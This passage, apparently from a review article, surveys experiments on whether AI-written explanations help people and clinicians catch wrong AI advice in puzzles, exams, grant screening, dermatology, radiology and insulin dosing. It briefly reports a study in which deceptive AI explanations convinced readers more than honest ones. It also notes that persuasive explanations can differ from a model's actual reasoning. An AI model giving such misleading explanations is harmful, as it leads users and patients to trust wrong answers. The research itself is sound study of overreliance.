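In most of those experiments, the explanation was a set of highlighted words, a chart or a similar past case, which people had to interpret. A language model can explain its answer in ordinary prose, as a colleague would. Suppose a patient with heart failure has a cough, a slightly raised white-cell count and cloudy lungs on the X-ray. A model that wrongly diagnoses pneumonia can cite all three findings accurately, and it could write an equally convincing paragraph for heart failure.

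People like explanations written by language models. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Martens and colleagues in which members of the public found a written account more convincing than SHAP values alone in 93% of cases. The explanation may also be all that people see of the model's reasoning. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary instead of the full reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) points out that readable, persuasive text can differ from how the model reached its decision. Such text could still help people decide, which researchers can test directly.

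### Visual puzzles and logic problems

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students. In the first, 27 students solved up to 16 puzzles in which they picked the panel missing from a grid of shapes. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, and could change their answer after each.

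| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI advice | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but adding an explanation increased only their confidence. However, these results combine two kinds of explanation. The students read text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one block of puzzles and saw a heatmap from a different model in the other.

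The second experiment separated the two. It divided 100 students into five groups and gave them ten hard puzzles, of which the AI got six right. Students without AI were right 24.6% of the time. The four groups with AI were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time and did not differ significantly from one another. Students who read the language model's reasons followed 84.2% of its right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who instead saw the probability the AI gave each option corrected 37.5%. The differences in correction rates narrowly missed statistical significance.

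The third experiment had a very different result. Another 80 students answered ten logic problems from the American law school admission test, again with an AI that was right about six:

| What students saw | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and a language model's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
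| Answer and an expert's reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read the language model's reasons accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, which is what a good explanation should achieve. They were also the only group to score above the AI's own accuracy of 60%. The other groups would have done better, on average, by accepting every answer.

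Fok and Weld's idea of verification may explain the contrast. A reader can compare each step of a written argument with the wording of a logic problem and notice one that does not follow. The reader has to turn a paragraph about shapes back into shapes before checking it. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, but they note that the experiments also used different models. ChatGPT-5 wrote the reasons for the logic problems, and it may have written better ones.

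The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Each group had 20 students and only four wrong AI answers to correct. If the model's reasons for one of those four contained an obvious mistake, that question alone could have produced most of the gap between 27.5% and 47.5%. Bansal and colleagues, whose earlier experiment supplied the expert explanations, found no gain from explanations on questions the AI got wrong. Marusich and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which people who answered law-test questions with a language model's help did 4% worse than the model alone.

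### Narratives that try to persuade

Marusich and colleagues tested whether more persuasive text does more harm. They recruited 320 people online and asked them to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o gave them its own predictions, which were right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction, while the others also read an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to discourage people from skipping it.

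The type of explanation did not significantly affect accuracy. People relied on the AI most when the text was neutral and less when it was most extreme, although the researchers had expected reliance to increase as the text became more persuasive. Only the neutral group followed the AI significantly more than people who saw the prediction alone. The extreme texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off.

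The extra reliance did not improve accuracy, and an exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of it was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, and explanations narrowed that difference.

The explanations in this experiment did not make participants more accurate, even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help when people get such feedback, but these participants made only 26 decisions each, including practice, and may not have had time to learn which explanations to doubt.

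GPT-4o was arguing for its own predictions here, but a model can also argue for something its operator knows to be false. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which an AI called news headlines and trivia statements true or false, with or without giving a reason. The deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones, so users cannot treat a persuasive explanation as a sign of an honest system.

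Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as stand-ins for people reading explanations of energy forecasts. The same two models had written the explanations. When estimating how far off a forecast was, the stand-ins were right 41.7% of the time with SHAP values and the forecasting model's error statistics, and 39.2% of the time when they also had a written explanation. Written explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and they made the stand-ins worse at flagging unreliable forecasts based on abnormal data. The findings resemble those from experiments with people, but they are evidence about how language models respond to text, and engineers might respond differently.

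### Answers that people cannot check

In May 2026, Palod and colleagues reported an experiment in which 125 people who had finished high school judged answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers chose problems that the participants could not easily solve. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

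One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it had generated before answering, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth read an explanation that another model had written afterwards to defend the answer. The last group read a two-sided explanation, which gave the other model's arguments for and against the answer. For the patient with heart failure, a two-sided explanation of the pneumonia diagnosis might include the fact that a cough and cloudy lungs also fit heart failure.

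The last column below is a calculation, not a result. It applies each group's behaviour to an AI that is right 80% of the time instead of 50%:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Correct judgements if the AI were 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 57.5% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 69.2% |
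| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 62.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 67.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 64.8% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations help them tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't fully support this. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was lowest with the two-sided explanation (40.9%) but highest with no explanation (47.3%). The researchers attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

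The two-sided format produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, about seven percentage points below showing the answer alone. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance would typically produce a difference of about that size between two groups. The main results have no significance tests.

Even if the differences are real, the two-sided format's value depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with a one-sided explanation, it led people to accept 11 fewer of every 100 wrong answers, but also six fewer of every 100 right ones. This helps overall when half the answers are wrong. Once the AI is right more than about 64% of the time, people lose more by rejecting right answers than they gain by rejecting wrong ones. A hospital might still prefer the two-sided format for a diagnosis where rejecting a right answer does little harm and accepting a wrong one does a great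 deal.

People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They rated 83.0% of the one-sided explanations helpful, compared with 72.4% of the two-sided ones and 56.5% of the traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged correctly 55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% when they found the trace unhelpful. Most of the answers that came with traces they found unhelpful were wrong, so a confusing trace may have been a useful warning.

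### Screening proposals for a health competition

These experiments used puzzles, exam questions and old records. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested written explanations on real work. The researchers, from Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social enterprises, had 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screen 48 entries to a 2024 competition on global health equity. The screeners decided which entries were good enough for the next round.

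Each screener worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI help, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or the recommendation with a written rationale. Screeners were nine percentage points more likely to fail an entry with either kind of AI help than without it. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry or failing it on objective criteria. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts were influenced as much as other screeners.

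A screener who reads that an entry fails an objective criterion can check the entry. If the rationale calls the idea unoriginal, the screener has no fact to look up and may be persuaded by a well-written paragraph. Mouse-tracking data are partly consistent with this account. Screeners who clicked more on a recommendation to fail an entry on objective grounds were more likely to override it, especially when they had a rationale. But they may have clicked more because they already disagreed and wanted reasons to justify their disagreement.

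*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper, reports an experiment covering 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners given AI recommendations made better decisions than unaided screeners, but adding rationales to the recommendations brought no further improvement. The researchers also found signs that rationales might lead screeners to reject promising but unconventional entries.

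A later version of the research is more negative. It found that recommendations alone improved decisions but written explanations did not (quoted in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). Screeners given explanations were less likely to override the AI when it was wrong, and they rejected substantially more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The researchers attribute this to people accepting persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

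"Wrong" here means that the AI disagreed with the expert panel, which can also misjudge new ideas. Nobody knows which rejected entries would have succeeded, so an organisation could use such a system for years without noticing that its explanations were making screeners too willing to reject ideas.

### Evidence that people can look at

Explanations may help more when they direct people to something they can check. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 online workers who evaluated an AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. Every participant could open the two documents the AI had used. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty that identified where the documents conflicted with each other or with the claim.

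Participants said the documents were the most useful source, whether or not the AI was right and whichever explanation they saw. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but went back to them if the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. The more people trusted the AI, the more they tended to use its explanations rather than the documents, so those at greatest risk of accepting a wrong verdict were the least likely to check it.

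The experiment cannot show how much the documents improved decisions, because everyone had them. In a pilot, the researchers first asked people to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit, and many read the documents and ignored the AI. This suggests that people may not need the AI's reasons when they have the evidence and enough time to read it. The researchers then set a five-minute limit and asked people instead whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

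An eye-tracking experiment on nurse scheduling also suggests that explanations can draw attention away from the evidence. According to *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants who received explanations with the AI's recommendations looked more at the explanations and less at the shift plan they had to judge. They valued the explanations, but did not accept significantly more or fewer recommendations. The layout may partly explain this result, since three of them never noticed the explanations.

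There is some evidence that written explanations improve decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on several kinds of data, they raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave a separate recommendation for each kind of data. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), so the gain seems to have come from people accepting correct advice more often.

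Contradictions within an explanation and links to sources may offer more protection against wrong answers. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which language-model explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies reduced their reliance on wrong ones. Readers can notice a contradiction without any outside knowledge. If a doctor reads that a patient's temperature is normal and, in the next sentence, that the patient has a fever, the doctor has a reason to open the record.

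Sources are of limited help if people do not read them. Warren and colleagues note that participants in an earlier question-answering experiment opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. Its researchers had chosen reliable sources, and Warren and colleagues suspect that participants were responding partly to the sources' reputation. If so, a link to a respected medical journal could reassure a doctor even if the article did not support the diagnosis.

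## What studies with clinicians found

Clinicians are trained in the task, unlike most participants in the experiments described so far, so they have a better chance of noticing when an explanation makes no medical sense.

### Heatmaps from a biased model

The Michigan experiment ran in 13 US states from April 2022 to January 2023. The 457 clinicians judged two written cases without AI, three with ratings from a sound model and three with ratings from a deliberately biased one, such as the model that responded to age. Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the ratings changed that figure, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

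| What clinicians saw | Sound model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Rating and heatmap | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased ratings lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than the sound ones raised it. By these figures, clinicians who saw only ratings would benefit on average if fewer than about one rating in five were biased. With heatmaps, the limit would be about one in three, but that increase depends on small differences between the groups. On the biased ratings, clinicians with heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those without, with an interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Heatmaps may have undone part of the damage, but clearly not all of it.

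The heatmap for the age-driven model highlighted bone instead of lung, but a clinician could easily have taken this for a flaw in the heatmap rather than in the model. Heatmaps often look odd even when the model is sound. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, describes some types as noisy and notes that Grad-CAM may highlight broad regions instead of precise structures. Someone who has seen only a few heatmaps can't tell whether an odd one is just imprecise or shows that the model is using the wrong evidence.

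A highlighted area can also contain several things. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) gives the example of a heatmap that covers a mole and the ruler or surgeon's pen mark beside it. On a chest X-ray, ribs lie over the lungs, so a broad patch may cover both. The biased rating might not have looked suspicious either, since an 84-year-old who is struggling to breathe may well have pneumonia.

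In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians preferred explanations that combined a box around the finding with a written report. Across the formats in the survey, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

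Written reasoning produced one of the most favourable results so far. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. The scans and short descriptions they used came from a series of puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and typed their diagnoses in their own words.

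One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no reasoning. Neither of the other formats was significantly better than no AI.

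But asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer as well as its explanation. In the table, the last two columns show how often radiologists followed GPT-4's diagnosis, first when its explanation was right and then when it was wrong:

| Format | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 90.1% / 81.2% | 25.0% / 30.6% |
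| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 87.7% / 75.0% | 63.3% / 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 points | 90.8% / 94.0% | no such cases / 30.4% |

With 20 cases, the difference between 75% and 80% is one case, so one extra right answer from GPT-4 could raise a group's accuracy by at most five points. The effect is probably smaller, because some radiologists would have got the case right despite wrong advice.

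Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning over the bare diagnosis in a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. They then analysed only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. On these, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 77.6% without AI, and step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. The researchers point out that this analysis excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference. It also uses less data, so it could miss a real effect. Even so, the list did slightly better than the other formats on these cases but worst of the AI formats overall, which suggests that much of its overall disadvantage came from GPT-4's poorer first choices.

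The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians judge whether advice is right. Their figures support this when the reasoning format is compared with the list format, whose readers followed most of the wrong diagnoses. The researchers suggest that a list of five options can look complete, so physicians stop considering anything else. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. They also followed right diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the reasoning was wrong, compared with 81.2% for the diagnosis-only format. This comparison is rough because the percentages are based on different cases for each format. Still, the reasoning seems to have helped more by persuading radiologists to follow GPT-4, which was usually right, than by helping them detect its mistakes.

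Layout seems to matter less. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, showed 22 general practitioners an AI's reasons for a lung diagnosis as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The layout affected how long the doctors took and how much they trusted the system, but not their accuracy. They were right more than 95% of the time even when the AI was less reliable, so no layout could have improved their accuracy much.

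### Skin lesions: lay people and physicians

Dermatologists have had mixed results with explanations. In the 2023 melanoma study, explanations raised their trust and confidence but not their accuracy. In a later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with the AI's prediction and 82.7% when they also saw an explanation. The gain was statistically significant, with an effect size of 0.29, about three times the average in Haag's meta-analysis. However, while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse.

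A much larger study compared people with and without medical training. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, first asked 623 members of the public to decide whether moles in 12 photographs were harmless or were melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, similar images, or an explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. The table shows the change in accuracy from people's unaided decisions, in percentage points:

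| What lay people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Written explanations gave the best overall results because the AI was right five times out of six. Based on these figures, they would give better results than the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

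That calculation counts all mistakes equally. Missing a melanoma is far worse than worrying about a harmless mole, and most of the improvement with AI came from people recognising harmless moles.

Xu and colleagues reported that GPT-4V rarely invented features but often cited ambiguous ones. In one case the AI mistook a harmless, irregular mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that one half did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, but a lay person would not know that harmless moles can be lopsided too.

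The researchers gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task: naming a skin disease from a photograph, with up to three guesses. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without AI, the physicians' first guess was right in 11.5% of cases. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a report on the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, gives an improvement of 25.8% with the bare prediction and 17.7% with written explanations. Chance could explain the difference, so the explanations added no measurable accuracy beyond the bare prediction. But the confidence of physicians who read them better matched whether they were right. This could help patients, because a doctor who is rightly unsure can refer them to a dermatologist.

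Xu and colleagues describe experienced physicians as resilient to the AI's errors, but the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall. If their unaided accuracy was about 11.5% on the cases the AI got wrong, bad advice could have lowered it by at most about 11.5 points. Lay people started at 69.7% on their easier task, so their accuracy could fall much further.

A fairer comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that the students deferred noticeably more to wrong advice. Experience therefore seems to protect physicians somewhat, though they too deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis.

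The physicians also made limited use of the AI's good advice. With its help, their first guess was right about a third of the time, and one of their three guesses was right about 60% of the time. Copying the AI's answer would have made them right about 79% of the time. Many apparently listed its suggestion second or third, which is a sensible way to keep an option open but ranks the most likely diagnosis too low.

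### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

Doctors who find out what happens to their patients might discover that an AI is wrong even without an explanation. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 105 physicians and 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

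The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Yet the physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others. On average, each physician left about 13 of the 30 "low-sensitivity" patients untreated, so six or seven fewer recovered than if the physician had treated all 30. Among the "highly sensitive" patients, one or two fewer recovered.

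Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

In a second experiment with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating was zero for both.

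For patients labelled highly sensitive, the ratings in both experiments were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The physicians may have judged the drug mainly by those recoveries, without allowing for patients who got better on their own. In the second experiment, the label influenced whom the physicians treated and therefore what evidence they saw. A typical physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show clearly that untreated patients recovered just as often.

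The physicians knew nothing else about the patients and were not told whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a classification can be reasonable under such uncertainty. The experiments also included no explanations, so they do not test Berger and colleagues' idea that explanations help when people get outcome feedback. They do suggest that feedback alone may not correct overreliance, even when it is immediate and accurate, which it seldom is in hospitals.

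### Faulty reasons for an insulin dose

An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is not. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients. The clinicians first worked without AI, then saw the AI's recommended dose, and finally saw the dose with a list of the factors behind it. The researchers measured error against doses chosen by three specialists:

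| What clinicians saw | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Adding the explanation did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the dose alone. Clinicians also saw the same cases each time, at least a week apart, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

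In ten cases, the researchers secretly made the explanations faulty by shuffling the factors and their contributions so that the reasons contradicted medical knowledge. They left the recommended dose unchanged. The benefit of the AI shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians. But the measure of benefit combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so a clinician who noticed the faulty reasons and sensibly became less confident would also have scored lower. The results suggest that faulty explanations can make good advice less useful, but ten cases and eight clinicians are too few to estimate the harm reliably.

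The normal explanations raise a different concern. After specialists reviewed early versions, the researchers added rules to align the explanations with medical knowledge. In one example, a patient's blood sugar had risen after a cut in insulin. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose, but with the new rules, it showed the combination raising the dose, as a doctor would expect.

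He and colleagues treat the original version as a mistake in the explanation, but it might have accurately reflected a mistake in the model, like the negative effect of asthma on predicted risk in Caruana's pneumonia data. Rules that make explanations medically plausible could hide such a mistake from the clinicians best able to recognise it.

### What expertise changes

Less experienced clinicians often gain more from AI than experienced ones, but not always. In the insulin study, accuracy improved significantly for junior clinicians and hardly at all for senior ones. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and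 colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. AI help improved performance by similar amounts for experts and non-experts in nine studies, more for non-experts in six and more for experts in two.

Experts can reject correct advice from an AI, although they may also be better at resisting wrong advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI's answer. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, professors switched to its answer 66% of the time, compared with 80% for junior residents and 84% for senior residents. The professors should have switched more often. When they rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases, while clinicians of all levels who switched were right 96% of the time.

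Training in the use of AI doesn't eliminate overreliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had received such training and were free to ignore a language model's recommendations. Those who saw error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those who saw flawed ones scored 73.3%. The difference was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment.

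Expertise may matter most for how a clinician can use an explanation. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe interviews Xu, who suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. This fits one study in Jackson and colleagues' review, which found that when the AI was uncertain, explanations helped experts but not non-experts.

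Even so, medical knowledge does not make explanations reliably useful. Thirteen studies in the review measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations increased the damage done by wrong advice. These counts don't show the size of each effect, but they are consistent with the small average benefit Haag found across other tasks.

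### From written cases to consultations

Nearly all of these studies used written cases or images, called vignettes. Vignettes let researchers give many clinicians the same problem with a known correct answer, but they leave out much of a doctor's work. Someone has already chosen the relevant facts, and the participant cannot examine the patient, ask another question or order a test.

Researchers also decide how often the AI is wrong. In the Michigan experiment, half of the AI ratings came from a biased model, a larger share than any hospital would knowingly tolerate. Doctors who rarely see the AI make an error may check it less carefully, so vignettes could underestimate how often they would follow wrong advice. But doctors treating real patients also have more ways to discover an error and more reason to look for one. Vignettes are good evidence that explanations can fail to expose wrong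 advice, but we can't use them to reliably estimate how many patients this would harm.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an AI assistant in conditions closer to ordinary practice. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model, and had to ask for the information they needed. In some consultations, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons. The physicians' final three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer.

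The study also measured overreliance more carefully than most, because the assistant generated suggestions in every consultation but physicians saw them only in some. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians made the same mistake 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% if they could not. The 17-point difference could be due to chance.

The researchers chose difficult cases, and the physicians without the assistant could not consult any reference material. Both choices make the assistant look more useful than it would in normal practice. At least one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. Because the assistant always showed its suggestions and reasons together, the study cannot separate their effects.

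### Live practice and AI working alone

There is much less evidence from real care. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025. About 86% reported positive results, but these included time savings and user acceptance as well as better decisions. Few studies measured what happened to patients. Only four of the 26 studies on treatment and planning did so in real care, using outcomes such as asthma attacks, surgical complications and deaths.

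Jackson and colleagues cite two live deployments in which clinicians rejected AI recommendations that conflicted with their initial judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change. Underreliance may therefore be a bigger problem in some hospitals than the vignette studies suggest. Clinicians in the deployments had to decide whether to act on the advice, whereas participants in an experiment only have to type an answer.

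Britain's health service already uses AI to assess suspected skin cancers. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* describes an audit of 1,230 lesions at one NHS trust over three months from November 2024. For 58% of the lesions, the patient went straight from the AI assessment to an in-person appointment with a dermatologist. For the rest, a dermatologist first reviewed the AI assessment, then either discharged the patient or referred them for an appointment. The audit was not a randomised trial, so it cannot isolate the effect of explanations.

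Clinicians working with AI do not always do better than AI alone. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those who read its reasoning. Jackson and colleagues cite a similar result from Goh and colleagues, in which a chatbot alone did better than physicians, but access to it did not improve their diagnostic reasoning.

More recent models have also beaten specialists on some prepared cases. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence versus 263 pediatric clinicians for childhood exanthems* compared AI systems with doctors on 61 cases of childhood rashes. ChatGPT, using GPT-5, correctly diagnosed 86.9% of the cases, while the median specialist correctly diagnosed 75% (46 cases). But results vary greatly with the task. In *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, a 2026 study of nail disorders, four chatbots were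 right 25.0% of the time on average, compared with 70.6% for dermatologists and 85.0% for specialists in nail disease.

These comparisons also leave out the work of preparing a case. In the rash study, the AI received photographs together with clinical details. In earlier work by the same researchers, the same models were right as little as 30.6% of the time without those details. A doctor who asks the right questions and records the answers accurately may therefore contribute a great deal to a diagnosis, even if the AI is better at interpreting the finished record.

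## Designs that help people catch wrong advice

Explanations often make people more willing to follow AI advice without making them better at spotting its mistakes. A hospital can also change when doctors see the advice, what they know about its reliability, and which cases reach them.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A doctor who sees the software's high pneumonia rating before examining the X-ray may look only for signs of pneumonia. The simplest remedy is to have the doctor record a diagnosis before the software shows its rating. This is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick judgement so that people think a case through. Medicine and aviation have long used others, such as checklists.

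Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the decide-first design, participants gave an answer, then saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation and could change their mind. The other two designs made participants wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it. For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and others had no AI. These are the results for picking out the ingredient:

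| What participants saw | Followed wrong advice | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation immediately | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% | 57% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced overreliance, but wrong advice still left participants much less accurate than those without AI, who answered 49% of the same questions correctly.

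Overall accuracy hardly changed. By these figures, when the AI was right, participants answered correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with a forcing design. This loss offset most of the gain they made when the AI was wrong. The researchers pooled the three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

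Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate suggestion (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). The more people liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose its software by user ratings could therefore pick the version that leads to more overreliance.

The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy effortful thinking got both the ingredient and its replacement right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. For other participants, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

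Deciding first also takes time, because the doctor has to work through every case, including those the AI would have got right. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase people's mental load and worsen their performance.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score can help a doctor see which cases to check more carefully. A random forest's score is usually the share of its decision trees that voted for the answer, while a neural network's score comes from its final layer. People often struggle to use percentages, so *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an In-Mind article by psychologists, suggests showing low, medium or high confidence instead.

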